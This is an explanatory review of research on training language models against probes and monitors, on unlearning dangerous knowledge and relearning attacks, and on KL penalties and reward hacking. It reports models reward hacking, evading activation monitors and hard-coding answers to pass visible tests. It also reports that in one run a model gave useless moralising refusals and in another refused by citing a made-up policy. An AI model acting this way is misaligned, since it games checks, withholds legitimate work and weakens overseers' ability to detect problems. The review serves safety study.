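In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness runs, the probe loss excluded any answer token whose layer-19 activation was more than twice as long as the original model's median. Training through the probe made activations longer and eventually pushed some tokens past this limit, so the probe loss could no longer correct them, however harmful the text.

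Suppose that 40 of 100 tokens each have a loss of 2 and the others have none, for an average of 0.8. If the activations of 30 of those 40 grow past the limit, the loss leaves those tokens out, and the average over the remaining 70 falls to 0.29 even if the model writes the same words. Tracking the number of excluded tokens would reveal the problem.

A score can also be uninformative from the start. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on programming problems that it could appear to solve by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. Their probe detected hard-coded answers moderately well at the end of the code (AUROC 0.775), but during training they applied it at a later position, after a short added exchange about whether the model had responded truthfully. The score there was effectively zero from the first recorded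 step, and all three runs ended with 95% to 97% of responses passing the visible test but failing hidden ones. Training never had to lower the score, so this wasn't circumvention. Checking that the score differs between known good and bad responses at the exact position used in training would have caught the mistake.

### Gaming a frozen scorer

A frozen scorer prevents the model from lowering the score by changing its activations, but the model can still learn to write text that scores well for the wrong reasons. Fel and colleagues extended the frozen-reward runs to 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. Training went well by two measures, as harmfulness stayed at 0.01 and the original probe kept AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86.

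The answers had become almost useless. Responses to harmful prompts grew to the 256-token limit and consisted of moralising passages or strings of refusals. One from Llama began, "This information is not ethical or legal guidance is not appropriate". The two models answered only 40% and 58% of the safe prompts. Fel and colleagues suggest a KL or length constraint, but training already included a KL term throughout, so the constraint would have to be stronger or different. Stopping earlier would also have helped, since the frozen reward brought harmfulness below 0.05 within 10 to 20 updates.

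### How far a reward protects the detector

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, found a similar difference between rewards and losses in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They trained the model on programming problems whose automatic tests had flaws it could exploit. Their main detector summarised the model's sequence of activations in a few numbers, and they also tried a linear probe. When either detector supplied a reward, hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three runs, and the detectors still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of known hacks.

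When the detectors were included directly in the loss, most runs eventually returned to hacking. By step 720, none of the four detectors tested this way flagged any of the known hacks, even in two runs where the model rarely hacked. One of them still ranked hacking text above other text almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99, but its scores had all dropped below the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold might make such a detector work as a monitor again, although Ustaomeroglu and Qu didn't test whether it would also make the detector useful for further training.

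Two earlier results also suggest that a behaviour can remain detectable after training that uses probe scores. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), Wehner and Fritz report that toxicity remained detectable when probe scores determined which responses a model should prefer, but partly evaded detection when a probe penalty was added to ordinary fine-tuning. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reports that probes used as rewards to reduce false statements still worked as monitors after training.

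However, using a detector's score only in the reward doesn't guarantee that the detector will keep working. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on difficult programming problems in which it could overwrite the tests. They used a probe's score only as a penalty in the reward, but the model still learned to hack in most runs. In every run with this penalty, the model first found hacks that the probe already missed. Once hacking was common, the model's activations also shifted, so the probe gave the same text a lower score than it had with the original model.

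The two-term gradient doesn't rule this out. The reward doesn't directly push the score of a fixed text up or down, but an update that makes some responses more likely still changes the weights that produce the activations. The result may differ from Countdown because the incentive to hack was stronger. Qwen3-4B could initially solve only about 20% of the programming problems, so hacking was often the only way to earn the reward. Without a monitor, all runs on this hard set learned to hack, compared with 60% on an easier set. The probe was also less well matched to the task, because its training data came from elsewhere.

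Wong and colleagues found no such shift when they dropped flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. A dropped response contributes nothing to the update, so the detector puts less pressure on the model. But hacks that the probe missed still earned reward, and in some runs the model learned to hack anyway. The patterns in a detector's errors mattered more than its overall accuracy. Simulated detectors that were right only 70% of the time but erred at random did at least as well as real detectors of similar or higher accuracy, because their errors had no pattern for the model to learn.

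Training with gradients through the activations can damage a detector less than it did in Countdown. Fel and colleagues penalised OLMo-3-7B for using a sycophancy direction while training it on preference data. The original direction's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted probe still had perfect AUROC. The damage therefore depends on the penalty and the task as well as on how the penalty reaches the model.

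### Whether to train on interpretability signals

Some researchers argue that developers should avoid such training altogether, because they also need detectors to check whether training has worked, and training against a detector can make it useless as a check. Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique" in a 2025 essay of that name. The post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* argues more generally that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. Zhou and Tao cite several studies in which models learned to evade activation monitors while keeping the behaviour.

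In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, who also worked on the Qwen3-4B experiments, defends this research. He distinguishes differentiating through a probe from using its score as a reward. He also points out that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, so holding internal signals to a stricter standard would be inconsistent. Developers have long trained with reward models, which are often a linear readout from a language model's final layer. Nanda regards these as essentially probes and sees no sign that their use has ruined interpretability.

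Fel and colleagues add that the failures follow a pattern, since a suitable new probe can still detect a concept that has moved or become nonlinear. They therefore argue that developers should measure and manage the risk rather than avoid the technique. They acknowledge that other failures may exist, that longer training can worsen the damage, and that it is unknown whether their mostly favourable results will hold for frontier models.

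The case for managing the risk is strongest for behaviours that people can label. Refitting a probe requires examples of the behaviour, and the researchers had plenty in these experiments because they could see whether a model had opened a file or written something harmful. Wehner and Fritz expect internal detectors to be most useful for behaviours such as deception, which are hard to identify from outputs. But a developer would also struggle to label those behaviours reliably, which would make it hard to notice that a probe had failed or to fit a new one.

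A separate detector kept out of training may share weaknesses with the one used in training. In the harmfulness experiment, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, although the training signal came from layer 19. Wong and colleagues saw a similar effect with language models that judged the text. The accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A check that uses a different kind of evidence, such as running hidden tests on the model's code, gives better protection.

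Developers can also struggle to keep a signal out of training even when they intend to. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how this happened at Anthropic with chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. OpenAI seems to have avoided training against it. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's risk assessment doesn't currently rely much on monitoring this reasoning, which limits the immediate harm. But if a company uses the affected models' reasoning to start training later models, the later models' reasoning could also be harder to monitor.

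## Unlearning that hides knowledge instead of removing it

A monitor offers no protection once a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can run or fine-tune the model without the monitor. If the model contains knowledge that could help people build weapons, developers would rather remove that knowledge altogether. Unlearning is further training meant to remove it without repeating the original training. Most unlearning methods easily reduce their loss and make the model fail questions about the topic, but brief fine-tuning usually brings the answers back.

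*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates two aims that are both called "unlearning". One is to remove the influence of particular data, for instance when someone asks a company to delete their records. The other is to remove a capability that a set of examples illustrates. Work on dangerous knowledge aims to remove a capability, so its success depends on what the model can still do.

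### Forget losses and retain losses

The developer supplies a forget set, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, give the usual objective:

total loss = α_f × forget loss + α_r × retain loss,

where α_f and α_r are positive numbers that set the balance. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, compare several forget losses. In the table, π(x) is the probability that the model assigns to a forget text x, h is an activation on that text, and a subscript 0 marks the original model's value.

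| Method | Forget loss | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | log π(x) | Probability of the forget text |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | (2/β) log(1 + (π(x)/π₀(x))^β) | The same probability relative to the original model's |
| Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) | ‖h − cu‖² | Distance from a fixed random vector cu |
| MLP Breaking | max(0, h·h₀/‖h₀‖²) | Overlap with the original activation |

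Gradient ascent has no natural end, because log π(x) can fall without limit. NPO fixes this by shrinking its gradient as the text becomes less likely. With β = 1, the gradient is as large as in gradient ascent at the start, but only 0.18 times as large once the text's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value. RMU and MLP Breaking act on the network's internal activations. MLP Breaking targets the outputs of the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that seem to store most factual knowledge, and its loss reaches zero when each output is perpendicular to the original one.

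For gradient ascent and NPO, the retain loss is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. For RMU and MLP Breaking, it is the distance between the current and original activations on that set. None of these terms measures whether the weights still contain the knowledge.

In the earlier cases, the training data rewarded the behaviour that the penalty discouraged, so gradient descent kept favouring ways to satisfy the penalty while keeping the behaviour. Here nothing in the forget set rewards the knowledge, but gradient descent makes whatever change lowers the loss fastest, and that may not be a change to the knowledge itself. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) gives the example of the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". A model can make "Paris" less likely by forgetting this fact, by forgetting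 what a capital is, or by forgetting that an answer should follow "is". In the paper's test, unlearning the sentence weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakened the sentence itself.

The pressure to restore the knowledge normally comes from later fine-tuning. The retain loss can also create this pressure during unlearning, because retain texts rely on some of the same general representations. In one of Sondej and Yang's runs, a method called Circuit Breakers lowered accuracy on the topic being unlearned, but accuracy abruptly recovered before unlearning had finished.

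### The relearning test

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal strictly. For example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the final weights should not be predictably different from those of a model that had learned 1949 instead.

Nobody can directly check whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model's weights, but one proposed test checks indirectly. It splits a set of independent facts into two parts, T and V, unlearns both, then fine-tunes the model on T and measures its accuracy on V. Knowing the facts in T does not help in guessing those in V, so any large recovery on V must come from information still in the weights. To check this reasoning, the same fine-tuning was run on a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays. It reached at most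 31.2% on V, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. In experiments from 2024, among models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained knowledge, the rate was at least 88% for every method tested on knowledge from pretraining, including RMU and gradient ascent with a retain loss. The retain loss wasn't the main obstacle to removing the facts, since fine-tuning often recovered them even when unlearning had used no retain loss.

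Birthdays the model learned in a separate round of fine-tuning were easier to remove. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods but still high for the third, RMU. Benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is.

Later results mostly agree. On questions about cyberattacks, Xiao and colleagues found that gradient ascent cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 57.6% to 25.1%, and that fine-tuning on T brought it back to 57.0%. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a case in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed. Newer methods have not solved the problem. *BLADE* (2026) reports that both its own method and a recent competitor become less effective under relearning, and the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM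 Unlearning* (2026) resists relearning better than gradient ascent or NPO but less well than a retrained model. Both papers tested this by fine-tuning on the forget set itself, so some of the recovery may be new learning.

Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten data helps to distinguish recovery from new learning. *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) made this comparison for image generators. The unlearned model relearned forgotten handwritten digits more slowly than the retrained model learned them, but it relearned forgotten types of face faster, so information about the faces had survived.

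An unlearned model can also fail to regain accuracy under fine-tuning because it is damaged. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), models unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy under a modest amount of fine-tuning. Some other models regained little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed.

Recovering a forgotten class in an image classifier may not require fine-tuning the network's features. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, found that images of a forgotten class still formed a tight cluster in the features of several unlearned networks. Using the features of a handful of images to reset the final layer's weights for that class restored recognition. Unlearning had changed how the final layer used the features but left the features largely intact.

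### Dominant and minor components

Xiao and colleagues explain the reversals by the directions in which unlearning moves a model's activations. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in a set of activations and ranks them by how much the activations vary along each one. The first few directions, the dominant components, account for most of the variation, and the rest are minor components. Xiao and colleagues measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each component and what fraction of that movement fine-tuning reversed. Unlearning moved the activations most along dominant components, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. It reversed much less of the movement along minor components.

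They model the fraction recovered along component k after T steps of fine-tuning as

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T),

where σₖ² is the component's variance and c is a constant. Suppose one component recovers 95% in 10 steps. Then cσₖ² × 10 is about 3. A component with a hundredth of the variance has an exponent of 0.03, so it recovers about 3%.

| Variance relative to the first component | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
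|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 1/10 | 26% | 95% | ~100% |
| 1/100 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

Such a law can arise even with a single weight. Let a layer's output be wa, where the input a averages zero and has variance σ², and suppose unlearning has moved w away from its original value w₀. If w₀ fits the fine-tuning data, the average loss is ½σ²(w − w₀)². Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error w − w₀ by 1 − ησ², so after T steps a fraction of about exp(−ησ²T) remains. The weight recovers faster when its input varies more, because the same error then produces a larger gradient.

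The proof for whole networks is weaker. It assumes that training on one text shifts the activations on every other text by the same vector, which would rule out selective forgetting. It also shows that the fine-tuning gradients vary most along dominant components, but assumes without a full derivation that the speed of recovery is proportional to that variance.

The finding that unlearning mostly moves dominant components also needs careful interpretation, because it is about absolute movement. If unlearning halved every activation, the dominant components would move furthest because they started out largest. The difference in recovery is better evidence, since each component's recovery is measured as a fraction of its own movement.

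Under the formula, minor components recover slowly but do recover. Xiao and colleagues argue that no amount of fine-tuning on related data can reliably restore them, because they encode details specific to each text and the gradients from different texts cancel. But in their own calculation, the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the batch size, so even a weak signal shared between texts would emerge with enough data. Only details that T does not share at all would be safe from recovery.

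Sondej and Yang reached a similar view from a different measurement. In 50 runs, they recorded the accuracy on dangerous questions when the retain loss had risen by 0.1%. Later fine-tuning undid no more than the unlearning achieved after that point. They infer that fine-tuning repairs damage to general representations, since the fine-tuning data use those representations too.

### CIR and Minor Component Unlearning

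Sondej and Yang designed Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) to keep unlearning from affecting what texts have in common. The update to a weight matrix is a product of its input activations and the gradients at its output. Before multiplying them, CIR removes the mean and the leading principal components from both. It recomputes these components after every pass through the forget set because they drift. CIR uses gradient projection with the opposite aim from the defences described earlier, since it confines a deliberate change to directions that other knowledge does not depend on.

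Xiao and colleagues' Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) makes a similar change to the loss. It removes the activations' mean and leading components (32 of 4,096 directions in the cyberattack experiments) before calculating the forget loss.

A two-number example shows why MCU could help MLP Breaking. Suppose the original activation is (10, 1), where the first entry is the same for all forget texts and the second encodes one fact. The loss starts at 1. If training changes the activation to (−0.1, 1), the overlap with the original is −1 + 1 = 0, so the loss is zero even though the second entry hasn't changed. The second entry is an unmeasured direction in this case. With MCU, the first entry doesn't count towards the loss, so the loss stays at 1 until the second entry changes.

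The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP-Cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Method | Accuracy before relearning | Accuracy after relearning | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
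| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

Adding MCU alone to RMU barely helps, since accuracy after relearning falls only from 54.6 to 53.9 and the model loses general knowledge. CIR makes the largest difference. It lowers accuracy after relearning for MLP Breaking from 55.8 to 37.2 and preserves MMLU almost completely. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR lowers accuracy after relearning further, to 31.6.

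Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between accuracy before and after relearning, which MCU shrinks from 17.0 to 5.7 points. About half of that reduction comes from a higher accuracy before relearning, which rises from 20.2 to 25.9. Random guessing would score 25%, so the lower figure doesn't represent more complete forgetting, and part of the rise is only a return to chance. Relearning brings accuracy to about 12 points above chance without MCU and 7 with it. In a separate comparison of models that had almost the same accuracy before relearning, 23.6 and 23.9, MCU reduced accuracy after relearning from 38.9 to 32.6.

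The improvement looks real, but it is modest and the test is small. If V contains a fifth of the 203 questions, 5.6 points is about two questions. It is reassuring that on Qwen3-8B, MCU lowered accuracy after relearning by five to ten points on all three sets of questions. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a rival addition that trains the model so that small weight changes don't undo the unlearning. Combined with MLP Breaking and CIR, it did better than MCU on WMDP-Cyber (28.5) but worse on the other two sets.

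The test may not detect hidden knowledge after these methods. Deeb and Roger warn that it may fail if a model hides each fact in a separate part of the network, because fine-tuning on T would then leave the facts in V hidden. CIR and MCU deliberately push the changes towards directions specific to individual facts. If a direction matters only to a fact in V, fine-tuning on T may have no gradient along it, whether unlearning has destroyed that fact or only blocked access to it. Deeb and Roger did build one model that hid selected birthdays while still recalling others, and the test raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%, but they are unsure how far this result extends to knowledge hidden in other ways.

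Both methods also assume that what many texts share is irrelevant. Sondej and Yang note that this works for facts but not for tendencies such as deceptiveness, which may rely on representations that appear throughout ordinary text. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for removing toxic language. A small nonlinear classifier is trained to distinguish toxic from harmless continuations by their activations, and the language model is trained to make the classifier fail. Because the classifier is nonlinear, it detects some of the nonlinear codes that linear erasure leaves behind. A KL term keeps the model close to the original on harmless text. The paper reports better resistance to relearning than earlier methods in models of up to 2 billion parameters.

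### What the retain loss misses

A retain loss measures damage only on the texts it includes. Damage tends to be worst on text close to the forget set, which a general sample such as Wikipedia articles barely covers. *PreUnlearn* (2026) found that damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller on other knowledge from the same field, and smallest, but still present, in distant fields. Ha and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. Many methods kept average accuracy on retained classes high but did worse on the 2%, 5% or 10% of retained images most similar to the forgotten class.

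The retain loss can also miss worse answers to harmless questions that contain words from the forget set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes models that had learned to treat such words as triggers and gave worse answers whenever the words appeared. A retain set without those words would not reveal the problem.

RMU pushes activations on forget texts towards a random vector. Dang and colleagues replaced the random vector with a concept direction to produce side effects deliberately. With a direction from negative to positive sentiment, the chat model Zephyr-7B changed as follows.

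| Model | Dangerous knowledge (WMDP) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Negative film reviews labelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4 | 58.4 | 82.5% |
| Random direction | 25.4 | 55.8 | 77.1% |
| Sentiment direction | 26.5 | 54.8 | 43.9% |

The usual two scores barely differ between the unlearned models, but one model now misclassifies most negative reviews. Other target directions changed truthfulness and the tendency to refuse. Accidental effects of this size are unlikely, because a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular concept direction. But someone who chose the target vector could change a model's behaviour while claiming to make it safer.

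Strengthening the retain loss can interfere with unlearning. *CALIBURN* (2026) reports that, in the methods it compares, using retain data protects general ability but weakens forgetting. A broader retain set would catch more side effects, but the texts closest to the forget set are also most likely to preserve the knowledge being unlearned.

### Changing the outputs without changing the network

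Even a perfect output-based unlearning loss might not remove knowledge from a model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and a second on English alone to represent the ideal result of unlearning Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the KL divergence was close to zero. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. Because the two had behaved almost identically before fine-tuning, the difference came from what the bilingual model's weights had retained. An experiment with arithmetic gave the same result.

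A randomly initialised network trained to copy the same outputs, a method called distillation, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. It had learned only from those outputs, which contained little about Korean. Distillation still slowed relearning when the outputs came from a model unlearned with ordinary methods, although RMU gave a weaker result in arithmetic, where it had also been worse at separating the skills to keep from those to remove.

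Distilling into a fresh network takes a lot of computing power. UNDO, a variant by Lee and colleagues that needs less, partly overwrites the unlearned model's weights with noise and then repairs the model by distillation. Adding more noise slows relearning but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much computing power. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, so it suits cases where nobody can label the whole dataset.

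### Filtering the training data

Developers can also remove the relevant texts before pretraining, so that the model learns little that would later need to be unlearned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data without documents related to biological threats. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute and didn't harm the models' unrelated abilities. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

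Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On medical text, their largest filtered model (1.8 billion parameters) performed only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Filtering also worked better on larger models. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, although a model without knowledge of a subject might be expected to have trouble recognising which questions to refuse.

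The latest comparison, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), combines filtering with a forget loss. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles each model needed before it predicted those articles as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about 1 billion parameters.

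| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Change in loss on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | −0.02 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +0.06 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 million | +0.01 |

Applying RMU after training added little to filtering, while gradient ascent during pretraining raised the requirement twentyfold. The forget loss, which is easy to reverse in a finished model, therefore had a much more lasting effect when applied while the model was still forming its representations. The advantage was threefold at 113 million parameters and grew with model size.

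Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. On medical questions, unlike medical articles, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of fine-tuning. Part of the extra resistance may also come from making learning harder rather than removing more knowledge, since the filtered model had little medical knowledge to lose. The much larger figure from O'Brien and colleagues isn't directly comparable, because they tested specific knowledge, whereas a model can probably get better at predicting medical articles just by picking up their vocabulary and style.

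Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't repair an existing model, and it depends on recognising the dangerous texts in advance. It also affects only what a model learns in pretraining, so O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example in documents from a search tool. Adding Circuit Breakers helped against this, but none of the tested defences withstood fine-tuning combined with documents in the prompt.

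## KL penalties and rare, highly rewarded outputs

Lee and colleagues' bilingual model still had its knowledge of Korean in its weights, so a KL divergence near zero did not show that it had forgotten the language. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty averages over outputs, so a large but rare change in what a model writes adds little to the penalty.

### What the penalty permits

The reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback is most reliable for responses similar to its training data, so developers usually train the language model to maximise

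expected reward − λ × KL(π‖π₀),

where π is the distribution of responses from the model in training, also called its policy, and π₀ is the reference model's distribution. For any prompt, the policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ),

where r(y) is the reward for response y. With λ = 0.1, a response that scores one point more than another gains on it by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With a two-point advantage, the factor is about 485 million. A response that was a million times rarer than its rival would then become 485 times more common. The penalty makes rare responses harder to reach but doesn't exclude them if the reward is high enough.

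### The cost of a rare change

Suppose the reference model draws from a certain set of outputs once in a million responses, and training raises this to 1% without changing anything else. The KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats.

Each output in the set has become 10,000 times as likely. The logarithm of that factor is 9.2, and it applies to only 1% of the responses in the average. For comparison, one summarisation model described below ended 9.2 nats from its reference after training with an ordinary KL penalty.

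Whether the change raises expected reward by more than the KL penalty depends on how much reward the rare outputs receive. Suppose they are the one in a million outputs that the reward model overrates most. If the error has a Pareto tail with exponent 2, the probability of an error above x is 1/x² for x ≥ 1. One output in a million then has an error above 1,000, and the average error among those outputs is 2,000. Drawing from them 1% of the time raises expected reward by about 20. If the error instead has an exponential distribution with mean 1, the one-in-a-million threshold is 13.8 and the average above it is 14.8, so expected reward rises by only 0.14.

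The difference grows as the outputs become rarer.

| Share of responses after training | Share before training | KL (nats) | Rise in reward, Pareto | Rise in reward, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.082 | 20 | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ | 0.011 | 20 | 0.018 |
| 0.01% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0013 | 20 | 0.0023 |

With the Pareto tail, the gain in reward stays at 20 while the KL divergence tends to zero. A larger λ doesn't prevent this, because some rarer set of outputs always gives the same gain with a smaller divergence. With the exponential tail, the gain tends to zero along with the divergence. Concentrating on the most extreme outputs also raises expected reward less than making all the higher-scoring outputs slightly more likely, which would raise it by about 0.46 for the same 0.082 nats.

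### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an output and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential function of x. The Pareto distribution is heavy-tailed, while the exponential and normal distributions are light-tailed.

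If the reward of the reference model's outputs is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target expected reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy exceeds the target while staying below the limit. The proof uses the same construction as the table, assigning a probability of about c/t to rewards above t and then letting t grow. For language models, the result requires only that each step appends a token to the text and that the reward depends on the finished text.

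A companion theorem shows that if utility V is light-tailed, its expected value cannot rise much above the reference model's when the KL divergence is close to zero. When error is heavy-tailed and utility is light-tailed, a policy can therefore earn an enormous reward with almost no divergence and no gain in utility. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Neither theorem assumes that error and utility are independent.

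The reassuring result requires X and V to be independent. If they are also light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as λ falls towards zero. This is because the optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by exp(U/λ), which equals exp(V/λ) × exp(X/λ). When X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so weakening the penalty shifts the policy towards better outputs.

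Selecting for high scores can stop improving quality even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality V is a standard normal variable. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors. The average quality of the selected outputs therefore cannot rise much above 1, however strict the selection, whereas with independent errors it would keep rising.

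The tails of the error distribution also matter without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that accepts only outputs above a reward threshold. If the reward errors are independent of utility and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average utility of the accepted outputs falls back to the reference average as the threshold rises.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

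They also searched directly for text that Starling overrates. The best sequence they found scored well but had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the reference and gain less than 0.03 in expected reward. The KL penalty works well here because the reference model would practically never produce this sequence.

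This evidence makes catastrophic Goodhart less likely with these models but doesn't rule it out. A sample of 16,000 responses gives little information about one-in-a-million outputs, and the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible texts. The theorems show only that a bad policy exists. Training would still have to find it, and reinforcement learning can reinforce only the responses it samples. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during training.

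A bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure altogether, but clipping a reward creates another problem when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

If the tails are light, dependence between error and quality is a more plausible reason for reward hacking. Kwa and colleagues use this dependence to explain Gao and colleagues' 2023 finding that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers true quality. Training may favour features that the reward model overrates because people dislike the outputs that have them.

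### Results from training with and without KL

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking. They used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge and trained a smaller judge, based on Qwen3-14B, to predict its 0–9 scores. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B using the smaller judge's scores as the reward, with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At every weight, the gold-standard judge's scores showed a similar pattern of reward hacking.

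Heavy tails can't explain this failure, because no score exceeded 9. The smaller judge must have overrated outputs that training could reach despite the penalty. A penalty weight well above 0.1 might have prevented this, though the model would probably have learned less. The gold-standard judge was also fallible. In other runs, where the smaller judge reasoned before scoring, Llama earned high gold-standard scores by refusing to answer, claiming that a made-up usage policy banned the request, and praising its own refusal.

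Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, found that a KL penalty helped greatly with an ordinary reward model. They trained Pythia-1B to summarise text and used a language model to compare its summaries with human ones. The model's summaries won 25.6% of comparisons before reinforcement learning, 40.2% after training with a KL penalty and 7.2% after training without one. The final KL divergence was 9.2 nats with the penalty and 192.6 nats without it. The penalty evidently kept the model away from responses that the reward model scored far too highly. These results are compatible with Liu and colleagues', since a penalty can stop the model from exploiting reward errors far from the reference model but not those close to it.

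Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) explain a further limit of KL penalties in *Wrong the Same Way*. If an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 to every answer it accepts, including some wrong ones, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. The ratio of honest to hacking answers among them therefore stays the same as in the reference model.

For example, suppose the reference model gives a correct answer 30% of the time, a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10% of the time, and an answer that the checker rejects 60% of the time. With λ = 0.3, training multiplies the probability of each accepted answer, relative to rejected ones, by about 28. The three shares become 71%, 24% and 5%. A quarter of the accepted answers are still wrong, but the model gives these wrong answers more than twice as often.

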